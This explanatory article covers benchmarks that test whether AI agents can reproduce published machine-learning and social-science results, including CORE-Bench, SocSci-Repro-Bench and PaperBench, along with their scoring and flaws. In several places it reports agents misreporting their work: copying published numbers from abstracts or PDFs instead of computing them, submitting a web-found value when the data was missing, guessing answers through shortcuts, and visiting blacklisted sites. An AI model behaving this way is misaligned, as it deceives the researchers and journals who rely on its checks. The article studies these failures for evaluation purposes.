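# AI agents that reproduce research results: benchmarks, flaws in AI-written papers, and the cost of routine checking

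## What it means to reproduce a result, and why anyone checks

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again, independently of the people who first reported it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, the result is usually a number, such as the share of test questions that a program answers correctly. Computer code produces these numbers, but reproducing one often takes far more than running the code again, and sometimes nobody can do it. Until recently only people could do this work, and researchers are now testing whether AI agents can do it instead. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer and reads the output before issuing the next.

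### Three checks on one number

In an invented example, a team trains a program to name the species of bird in a photograph. It reports a test accuracy of 79.4%, the share of photographs held back from training that the program identified correctly. The best earlier method scored 77.0% on the same photographs, and the team credits the gain to its new way of training. With the paper, the team releases its artifacts: the code, the photographs, and the trained weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the finished model).

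The cheapest check is of computational reproducibility, which means getting a paper's reported results again from the authors' code and data. An agent given this job downloads the code and data, installs the software they depend on, resolves version conflicts, runs the authors' test script and reads off the accuracy. How well it does depends on both the language model and the scaffold (some papers say harness), which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, ran the same model, GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds on social-science papers and got better reproductions from one than from the other two.

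Someone also has to decide in advance which result the agent should reproduce. A paper may report dozens of numbers, and an agent free to choose among them afterwards could always pick one that came out right. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 100 recent papers, therefore sets a target before any agent starts: one experimental configuration, one measure, the reported value, the data it covers, and the threshold a run must reach. The 2026 team chooses the configuration that needs the least compute and still supports the paper's central claim. For the bird classifier, the target would be 79.4% accuracy on the held-back photographs with the training settings in the paper.

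If the team released its weights, the test script should give 79.4% almost exactly. If it did not, the agent has to train the model again. Training starts from random values and uses the photographs in a random order, so a faithful re-run might give 79.1% or 79.8%. The tolerance is the largest gap that still counts as a match. Kohler and colleagues give their top grade to a number within 2% of the original, which here would mean 77.8% to 81.0%. A tolerance of 10%, which one study below allows as a last resort, would accept 71.5%. That is worse than the earlier method's result, so such a match would not support the team's claim.

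Re-running the code can expose a misprint, a missing file, a script that crashes, or a headline number that came from another version of the model. It can also reveal undisclosed help. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which argues for lighter forms of verification, describes researchers who raise a score by pooling several models, barely mention this in the paper, and leave it out of the public code. But re-running can miss a mistake in the code itself. If the team's code had mistakenly trained the model on the test photographs, the agent would repeat the mistake and still get 79.4%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) rightly treats computational reproducibility as a minimal, though necessary, test.

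In a reimplementation, the agent gets the paper's description and the photographs, but not the original code. It writes new code and checks whether that code gives the reported result. The new code would be unlikely to repeat the accidental training on test photographs, so the accuracy might come out at 76.9%, a possible sign of the error. But the same 76.9% could come from a training setting that the team forgot to mention, or from a bug in the agent's own code.

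Researchers have argued for years over which of these two checks deserves the effort. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), machine-learning researcher Edward Raff makes the case for reimplementation. He argues that a paper should contain what its authors learned, and that if the result appears only when one runs their code, the paper has probably failed to capture it. The statistician David Donoho and his co-authors disagree with that view. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, quotes their objection that when two implementations disagree, nobody can find out why without comparing both sets of code and data in detail. Both arguments seem sound, and together they imply that a failed reimplementation calls for further investigation.

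Replication with new data tests a paper's claim on data the original team did not use. In the bird example, someone would have to collect and label new photographs. These might be harder or easier than the old ones, so the replication should not aim for 79.4%, but the new training method should still beat the old one by a couple of points. This check can expose a method that works only on the original test set, for instance because the team kept looking at its test score and stopped training when the score was high. Hicsonmez and colleagues list that habit among the field's common bad practices. The drawback is the need to obtain new data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 such tasks from the social and behavioural sciences and does not supply the new data, because human replicators are not given it either. If a claim fails on new photographs, the original work may still be sound and the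 claim may only be narrower than the team thought.

### The same words for different checks

Papers use these terms inconsistently, sometimes in opposite senses. Barba traced how that happened. In 1992, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his group at Stanford used "reproducible research" to mean work that a colleague could rebuild, including its figures, with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for an independent study with its own data. In 2009, Chris Drummond swapped the two words in a paper for a machine-learning workshop, and others followed him. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) also adopted definitions that conflicted with the older usage.

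The ACM has since swapped the two definitions, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) dates the change to 2020 and notes that some well-known researchers in the field switched their definitions too. So "reproducibility" in a computing paper from 2018 may mean what "replicability" means in one from 2022.

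Machine learning researchers use the word even more loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers presented as being about reproducibility or a near-synonym and found that they covered eight different subjects, including how to choose between two models and what incentives researchers have to be careful. Only 16.8% of the papers were mainly about a different team getting the same results from the original code and data. Benchmarks for agents have the same problem. The PaperBench paper calls its task replication, though it is reimplementation, since agents are not given the original code. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to what it tested, and it is safer to check which materials the replicators had.

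### How people fared before agents

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the best-known human attempt at reimplementation. Raff had spent years writing algorithms from published descriptions, many of them for his own software library. From his notes, he assembled 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, that he had tried to implement without the authors' code. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if his own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, but he applied looser rules in awkward cases. For example, he accepted a 300-fold speed-up where the paper claimed 700-fold, and as a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of those reported.

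He succeeded for 162 papers, or 63.5%, and failed for 93.

Raff then compared the two groups on 26 features. Readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, had the strongest relationship with success, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training begins. The year of publication made no detectable difference, which counts against the view that the problem is recent. Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. He points out that a reply may simply have kept him going, but the gap suggests that papers leave out much of what people need to repeat an experiment.

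The study is weaker than its reputation on why particular papers failed, because Raff did not record causes at the time. Looking back, he named unclear notation, missing steps, mathematical derivations left to the reader, and unstated settings that mattered a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

The 63.5% figure is not a rate for the whole field, because Raff picked papers that interested him. Some described famous algorithms for which lecture notes were available, which would raise the figure. But he regards it as a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. The figure also depends on how long he kept trying. One of his successes took four and a half years of on-and-off effort, and it would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four.

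Raff avoided the authors' code on principle, so his study cannot show what happens when code is missing. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They took 30 highly cited AI studies, dropped eight because the data or hardware was out of reach, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that had shared only data (33%). The samples are small, and in 12 of the 22 attempts the team gave lack of time as a reason for not finishing the experiments, so the gap might narrow with more hours.

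The obstacles Gundersen and colleagues logged were mundane. Twelve times, the paper was vague about how the method or experiment was implemented. Six times, it left out settings. Five times, the dataset the team found online did not match the one in the paper, and four times, the paper did not explain how the data was divided between training and testing. In the bird example, any one of these could change the 79.4% figure by a few points without anyone being dishonest.

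Even with the code and data, experts in a 2022 reproducibility challenge failed to reproduce over a third of the papers, according to *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, who built a benchmark for agents called CORE-Bench. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that only about 40% to 50% of papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 had public code, depending on the conference, and that the share fell at all five in 2025.

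### Why the question is pressing

These problems are harder to tolerate now that software writes papers. An AI-scientist system takes a research idea through experiments to a written paper with little or no human work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) puts the cost of one version of such a system, The AI Scientist, at about $10 to $15 per paper. *FARS* (2026) reports that a later system, FARS, produced 166 papers on 67 topics in its first public deployment. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), this took a little over 417 hours, or about two and a half hours per paper. At Gundersen's 40 hours per paper, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to check them all. FARS keeps its code and logs, which might reduce that time, but hardly by enough to make checking every paper practical.

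Peer review was already under strain. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites Springer Nature's count of 3.1 million submissions in 2025, up by more than 30%, and industry data showing that researchers accepted 22% of review invitations in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. It is unclear how much of the growth in submissions comes from AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, warns that the greater ease of producing papers does not by itself prove that more are arriving because of it. The survey still concludes that trustworthy evaluation is now the main bottleneck, because software can produce papers and reviews quickly but validating the evidence still takes a lot of work.

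More reviewers would not settle the matter, because reviewers seldom run any code. Hicsonmez and colleagues quote the policy of four major conferences, under which reviewers are "welcome" to read submitted code but "not required" to. In these researchers' experience, reviewers who do read it are mostly looking for missing details. A reviewer of the bird paper would judge whether 79.4% was plausible and whether the argument around it was coherent. A system that writes fluent papers can pass both tests with a number that doesn't match its own logs, and later audits have found such numbers. Using another language model as the reviewer does not obviously help. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one AI-scientist project in which language-model reviewers gave the system's papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

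The remaining option is to run the experiments again, at a scale that only software could manage. This raises two questions. The first is whether agents can get a stranger's code to work, or write their own from an incomplete description, and arrive at the published number. The second is whether anyone can trust what they report. When Kohler and colleagues let agents see the published results in early versions of their system, the agents often copied them. An agent that reports 79.4% may therefore have taken the number from the abstract without training a classifier.

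## CORE-Bench and other tests that supply the authors' code

CORE-Bench, which a Princeton team released in September 2024, is the best-studied test of whether agents can get other people's code to work. The best agent that year failed almost four in five of the benchmark's hardest tasks. By the end of 2025 an agent had passed nearly all of them, and the team declared the benchmark solved. How well this result applies to ordinary papers depends on how the team chose the benchmark's papers and scored the answers.

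### How CORE-Bench works

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code and data together with the software environment needed to run them. They chose it because these deposits, called capsules, usually run with little effort, while testing a single paper from elsewhere can take hours. The team started with 5,090 capsules and kept 90, each belonging to a published paper: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. To be kept, a capsule's code had to be in Python or R, finish within 45 minutes, start from a fairly simple command and give nearly the same results each time. The team also had to get it running on their own machines.

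CORE-Bench has 181 questions about what the code produces, between one and eight per paper. An answer may be a number the code prints, such as a model's test accuracy, or a result shown only in a figure, such as the correlation between humidity and gas in a plot of kitchen air quality. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly, and at least one question per paper is too open-ended to guess.

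Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the Easy level, the agent receives the code's output and only has to find the answers in it. At Medium, it receives the code, a Dockerfile (a file that tells a computer how to rebuild the right software environment) and instructions for using it. At Hard, it receives the code, the data and the authors' README, and must do everything else itself, including working out which command to run. Hard is closest to checking a paper in practice, and later work has concentrated on it. The team set aside 45 papers for developing agents, and the published scores come from the other 45.

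To mark the answers, the team ran every capsule three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 19 times out of 20. With three runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus t × s × √(1 + 1/3), where s is the standard deviation of the three results and t is about 4.3. The multiplier t is large because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If three runs of the bird classifier gave 79.1%, 79.4% and 79.8%, any answer from 77.7% to 81.2% would pass. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. When all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a discrepancy in the last decimal place counts as a failure, which caused trouble later.

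The correct answer is whatever the code produced when the team ran it, which may differ from what the paper reports. If the bird paper claimed 79.4% and its code gave 76.9%, an agent that answered 76.9% would pass. CORE-Bench therefore measures whether an agent can run code and read the output, but doesn't compare that output with the published number.

### A Hard task from start to finish

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a logged attempt at one task, which was to recover a result about the sharing of political news from a paper's third figure. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the task in CORE-Agent, the Princeton team's own scaffold. The agent found that a statistics package called bsts was unavailable. It installed the R programming language from scratch and ran only the scripts that the figure needed. It then passed the resulting plot to a vision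 model (a model that answers questions about pictures), which named the wrong group of people. The agent caught the mistake by comparing the answer with its own Python version of the analysis, and confirmed the right group by calculating the values directly in R. The attempt took 114 messages.

The same model needed only 63 messages in Claude Code, a coding scaffold from Anthropic, the model's developer. It traced the figure to two scripts, ran them, and calculated the group averages without looking at the plot. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, it tried to compile software that bsts depends on, although the figure did not require bsts, and ran out of time.

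In 2024 agents often failed at installation. One paper's code used a component of the network-diffusion package that worked only with version 0.6, but an agent running GPT-4o installed version 0.14.4. The agent realised that it probably needed an older release, but its budget ran out before its web searches found the right one. Siegel and colleagues point out that a person without further documentation might struggle too. The agent also looked for the paper's capsule on CodeOcean, where it could have found out what to install, but it could not create an account because its browser did not run JavaScript. The team has since blocked agents from the site.

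### From 21% to 95%

In the original tests, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o passed 60% of Easy tasks, 58% of Medium tasks and 21% of Hard tasks. CORE-Agent was a lightly modified version of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. The team added hints, such as listing the required packages before running anything, and an automatic check on the format of the answer file. Without these changes, AutoGPT with the same model passed 7% of Hard tasks.

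When Siegel and colleagues raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's score on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%. Agents that got stuck tended to stay stuck, so failed attempts cost an average of $2.59, compared with $0.54 for successful ones. The agents were also inconsistent. Over three runs on the test papers, GPT-4o solved 31% of the Hard tasks at least once but only 9% every time.

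A year later, progress still looked slow. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the same group's comparison of many models on shared benchmarks, lists CORE-Agent at 36% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at only 27% with GPT-5, released that August. CORE-Agent's highest score was 51%, with Claude Opus 4.1.

Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead. It passed 78% of the Hard tasks by automatic grading, against 42% for the same model in CORE-Agent. The team spent three days checking the result and in December 2025 published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. By then they had found that many of the remaining failures were correct answers. Some had fallen foul of the zero-width intervals, and others were reasonable readings of vague questions. One task had become impossible because a dataset was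 no longer at its web address, so the team removed it. The corrected score was 95%, with two real failures: the agent could not resolve a software conflict in one task and picked out the wrong result in the other. (The announcement counts eight regraded answers, but the two published percentages, 35 of 45 and 42 of 44, imply seven.)

So of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, 36 came from changing the scaffold and 17 from correcting the grading. This split is approximate, because the team did not publish a hand-graded score for the CORE-Agent run, which may have contained correct answers marked wrong as well. Nor did the new scaffold help every model, as these automatically graded scores show:

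| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or the detailed hints that had tripled GPT-4o's score in 2024 may have hindered stronger models. Either way, progress in 2025 looked slow partly because every model was tested in the same ageing scaffold. The better run also cost less. According to the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost $87.16 for all 45 papers, or just under $2 each, compared with $412.42 for the previous record holder.

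### Shortcuts, errors and a corrected version

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. When CORE-Bench became saturated, Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom had built it, kept it and studied the logs of the successful agents. They used language models to flag suspicious steps and checked the flagged cases by hand.

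They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had some defect. One question called for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because a popular plotting library always assigns its colours in the same order. Another called for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file, without running the paper's analysis. The errors included an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question called for the highest. In another task, the value on a curve depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, like the original authors, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Few of these problems mattered in 2024, because agents were still stuck on installing packages and seldom reached them.

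The team still gave credit when an agent took a shortcut by running only the part of the code that produced the requested number. They objected when an agent guessed the answer or took it from a file that existed before it ran anything.

The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, drops 16 old tasks, edits 15 and adds 10, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high after these changes, which suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for them. CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks, and several versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, passed 38. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, the combination behind the December announcement, passed 35, or 90%.

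The choice of scaffold still made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 passed 37 tasks in Codex CLI but only 20 in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort. For Opus 4.5, however, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code had shrunk from 36 points to 8. The reason is unclear because the tasks had changed and CORE-Agent now had five hours per task, while Claude Code had 45 minutes. Scaffolds with equal scores could also have different strengths. Opus 4.5 passed 32 tasks in each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

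When the code broke, agents that found the cause and repaired it got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap is unsurprising, since rewriting the code turns the task into reimplementation. In one run, broken links had left GPT-5.4's data folder empty. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one. The answer was wrong because the number came from a different experiment in the paper. If it had submitted the right number, an automatic grader might well have passed it.

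### Other fields, repeated runs and cost

Developers adjust their agents to do well on a known benchmark, so a high score may not carry over to unfamiliar work. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues assembled CORE-Bench OOD (for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the tasks used before). It has 19 tasks: ten in engineering, five in physics, two in economics and two in computer science. The twelve configurations of Codex CLI they tested each passed between 84% and 100% of the tasks.

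This is decent evidence that the skill extends beyond the original three fields, but the claim that accuracy is saturated there too is much weaker. The team counts two agents as tied when the gap between their scores is at most 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/√n + b(1 − b)/√n), where a and b are the scores and n is the number of tasks. The usual formula divides by n rather than √n, so using √n gives 19 tasks the same effect as about four in the usual formula. For the top five agents on CORE-Bench OOD, a gap of up to 29 points would have counted as a tie. With so few tasks, the test could hardly have distinguished the agents, whatever their abilities. The new tasks also keep the structure of the old ones, so they test a change of subject more than a change in how tidily researchers package their code.

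The team also ran five Codex CLI agents on v1.1 five more times each to test their consistency. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, although five agents are too few to establish a pattern. The agents passed 93% of the time across all the runs, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agents were less confident when more of their commands had failed, but failed commands are routine in this work and had no relation to the outcome. A journal that used such agents could not rely on their stated confidence to decide which results a person should recheck.

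Reliability also depended on the version of the software that ran the model. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where the agent issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97% score of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and cost about 60% less. In a small randomised experiment by the same team, people finished reproductions about twice as fast with an agent as without one.

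### Social science with the names removed

CodeOcean makes authors specify the software their code needs. Most public archives do not, and their contents are often messier, with missing packages and file paths that exist only on the author's laptop. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, drawn from five online repositories. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and result files from the materials, and the agents had no access to the web. Unlike CORE-Bench, this benchmark includes only results that matched the published findings, in all three of the team's own runs. (Biomedicine has a smaller benchmark, ClaroAI-Bench, with 35 papers.)

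Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, usually because it could not fix a missing package or a bad file path, and about a quarter of the answers it produced were wrong.

Nadgir and colleagues reported a score of 97% for the same OpenAI model on CORE-Bench v1.1, also in Codex CLI. The low score here is probably due partly to messier materials, but the set-ups also differed. For instance, Nadgir's agents had full web access. Codex was also sensitive to its instructions. It scored 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude Code and 62.1% after the researchers added advice on fixing common problems. Because performance can vary this much with conditions, the results are a weak basis for ranking the two products.

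Ten of the tasks have no obtainable answer because the authors could not share some of their data. For example, one paper on cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States came with only the German responses, so the correct answer to a question about the Americans is "No Data". Claude Code recognised all ten cases in every run. The researchers then repeated the whole test with a PDF of the original paper in each folder. Overall scores rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex, and the share of papers on which Codex failed to produce output fell from 27.0% to 5.6%. But on the "No Data" tasks, Claude Code dropped from 100% to 63.3% because it began taking the missing numbers from the paper. Codex scored 90% on these tasks with the PDF, but it is unclear whether that was a decline, because the study lists its score without the PDF as 100% in one place and 90% in another.

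In a further test, the prompt encouraged the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the "No Data" tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The study presents this as evidence that leading instructions corrupt the check. That seems right for Codex, but Claude Code had done no better with the PDF and neutral instructions, so having the paper seems to have been enough to lower its accuracy. Small differences mean little with only 30 attempts per condition (ten tasks, three runs each). Still, the pattern fits the copying that Kohler and colleagues saw in their early system, so anyone who wants an independent check should keep the published results from the agent and make the comparison afterwards.

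An agent might also have seen a paper during training and remember its results. To check, the researchers asked the agents to identify each paper from its anonymised code and data. Claude Code correctly gave the title, authors, journal and year for 11.1% of the papers, and Codex did so for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended. Both findings are evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, although an agent could remember a number without being able to name the paper it came from.

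The same researchers also tested both agents on CORE-Bench's 28 social-science papers. With titles and authors visible, as in the original benchmark, both agents reproduced every paper. With that information removed, Claude Code reproduced 81.0% of papers and Codex 69.0%. The researchers conclude that the agents had used the names to retrieve answers instead of computing them, but there is another possible explanation. The share of tasks for which Codex produced no answer rose from zero to 16.7%, which accounts for most of its decline. Either the agents had been falling back on known answers when code would not run, or removing the names broke some of the code. Until someone checks the logs, which could settle the question, it is safest to assume that near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench somewhat overstate how well agents run code.

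### Papers chosen because they run

A bigger reason for caution is that a score of 95% on these benchmarks does not mean an agent could reproduce 95% of published papers, as both teams make clear. CORE-Bench contains only papers whose code its team had already got to work, and SocSci-Repro-Bench excludes any paper whose code failed to produce at least two of its main figures or tables. Selecting papers this way is a sensible way to test agents, because a failure is then usually due to the agent and not the paper.

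Attempts to reproduce ordinary papers fail far more often. Siegel and colleagues collected earlier studies of attempts to reproduce results with the authors' code and data. In finance, 484 of 1,008 attempts failed, and in a study across several fields, 1,480 of 2,000 did. An agent might overcome some of those failures by spending longer than a person would on installing old software, but it can't recover a dataset that the authors never uploaded.

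Selecting papers whose code runs also means that the benchmarks barely test whether an agent can tell when a result does not reproduce, which someone checking papers needs to know. "Does not reproduce" is never the right answer on CORE-Bench. It is right for ten of the 221 tasks on SocSci-Repro-Bench, so an agent that invented a number for each of those ten would lose less than five percentage points. An older benchmark, REPRO-Bench, is closer to real checking. It covers 112 social-science papers, some chosen for poor reproducibility, and the agent must grade each from 1 to 4. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, the best agent in the original tests chose the right grade only 36.6% of the time, though those tests predate the coding agents that did so well on CORE-Bench.

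Scores seem to fall when nobody has vetted the papers first. Agents do worse on the papers with released code in RECLAIM, the benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues. Nadgir and colleagues ran an experiment with people, using 20 papers that they had not confirmed to be reproducible. People working with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort recovered the published value in 18 of 25 sessions (72%), whereas the same model at that setting had passed 97% of v1.1 on its own. In some of the seven failures, the agent may have worked properly and found a real problem with the paper, because the team also recorded a failure when the released code lacked the steps that produced the result.

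## PaperBench and other tests that withhold the code

PaperBench, which a team at OpenAI released in April 2025, is the best-known test of reimplementation, where the agent must write its own code from the paper. The best agent in its main experiment scored 21%, but this did not mean that it had reproduced a fifth of the papers. The models tested are now long out of date.

### What the agent must hand in

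*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all from the small group chosen for Spotlight or Oral presentation. It excludes papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, as well as papers too vague to reimplement. The team approached the researchers behind 42 papers before those behind 20 had agreed to help. Like CORE-Bench, PaperBench favours papers on which an agent has a fair chance.

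The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. The addendum helps considerably, because vague descriptions were the most common obstacle that Gundersen and colleagues met when they reproduced AI studies by hand. The agent may browse the web and download datasets and software, but it may not use sites on the paper's blacklist, which covers the authors' code and any reimplementation online. The team searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses and reviewed the hits. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

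The agent has to reproduce the experiments in the main text, but not those that appear only in an appendix. It submits a folder of code containing a script, reproduce.sh, that must run everything from start to finish. The team then copies the folder to a fresh machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and runs the script. Only output from this run counts as evidence of a result.

In the bird example, an agent could not earn credit by leaving a file that gives the accuracy as 79.4%, because the script would have to produce the figure again on the new machine. But the agent has read the figure in the paper and could write a program that simply prints it. Rerunning the script would not by itself expose this, so the main safeguard is the separate grading of the code.

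### From leaf to root

Grading follows a rubric, a fixed list of requirements that the team wrote for each paper over several weeks with one of its authors. The agent does not see it. The rubric is a tree whose root is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The team divided this into smaller requirements, and divided those again, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are called leaves, and the 20 papers have 8,316 of them in total. A language model, which is cheaper than a human expert but less accurate, marks each leaf as a pass or a fail.

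A Code Development leaf passes if the source code seems to implement some part of the paper correctly. An Execution leaf passes if the fresh run carried out a particular step, such as training a model with the stated settings. A Result Match leaf passes if the output of the fresh run agrees with a finding in the paper, which is often a trend rather than a single number. One such leaf requires that removing a component of a forecasting method lowers the method's average score.

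Each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours. A small rubric for the bird paper might look like this:

| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training method (3) | The code implements the method correctly | Code Development | 2 | Pass |
| | The script trains the classifier and records its accuracy | Execution | 1 | Pass |
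| | The accuracy is close to 79.4% | Result Match | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison with the earlier method (1) | The code implements the earlier method correctly | Code Development | 1 | Pass |
| | The new method wins by about two points | Result Match | 1 | Fail |

A pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it. The first branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, and the second scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 0.5. The root scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.6875, so the submission gets 69%. An agent's overall score is the average over the 20 papers, which count equally even though one rubric has 69 leaves and another has 1,963.

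This submission earned 69% without matching any results. Starace and colleagues designed the scoring to allow that. They note that a rubric could consist only of Result Match leaves, because reproducing a paper means matching its results. They added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Of the 8,316 leaves, 566 (about 7%) are Result Match, although their share of the score also depends on their weights.

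### What the agents and the researchers scored

The team tested six models in a simple scaffold, with three attempts at each paper and up to 12 hours per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%, and the other four scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. When the team removed the option to stop and told the models to work one step at a time, o1 rose to 24.4%, above Claude's original score, but Claude fell to 16.1%. The choice of scaffold mattered as much here as on CORE-Bench.

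The scores for each type of leaf are more informative than the averages:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote a lot of plausible code but reproduced almost no results. Their scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that most of them never attempted the full experiments.

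For the human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell. Three people independently attempted each of four papers from the set of 20, and the team assigned participants the papers they felt most confident about. Participants had the same materials as the agents, usually the same type of GPU, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time within a four-week window and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and continued only with the best one.

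After 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the four papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. The team left out the fourth paper because the human attempt at it ended after 24 hours. On all four papers, o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

This comparison is small, and it somewhat favors the people because it sets the best of three human attempts against o1's average over three. The 8.9% is more surprising, because capable researchers who had 48 hours, papers of their choice and clarifications from the authors still failed most of the Result Match requirements. More time would presumably have helped, as it did for Raff, who sometimes returned to a paper for years. But 100% isn't a realistic standard, because the team found that the original authors' code is often incomplete or contains bugs and would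 not earn full marks.

### Grading code without running it

PaperBench is expensive to run, so the team also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev. It uses the same 20 papers, but nobody runs the submission and the judge grades only the Code Development leaves, so the bird submission above would score 100%.

Scores on Code-Dev are therefore much higher. With the scaffold that prevented early stopping, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Code-Dev scores also predict full scores poorly, with a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's two sets of scores. The variant does not test whether the code runs, the experiments finish, or the numbers match the published ones. Starace and colleagues say that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it, and the language model that served as judge agreed least with human graders on the leaves that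 Code-Dev grades. Code-Dev is useful for measuring how completely an agent has translated a paper into code that looks right, but this falls well short of reproducing the results.

### Systems that turn papers into code

Most of the later scores come from Code-Dev, because several groups have built scaffolds for turning papers into code and tested them on it. Each scaffold adds to the basic loop of reading, writing and running. PaperCoder, introduced in *Paper2Code*, plans the whole codebase, works out the implementation details, and only then writes the files. AutoReproduce tries to recover details that authors took from earlier work and that papers often leave out. According to *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), it follows the citations and retrieves pieces of code from related papers.

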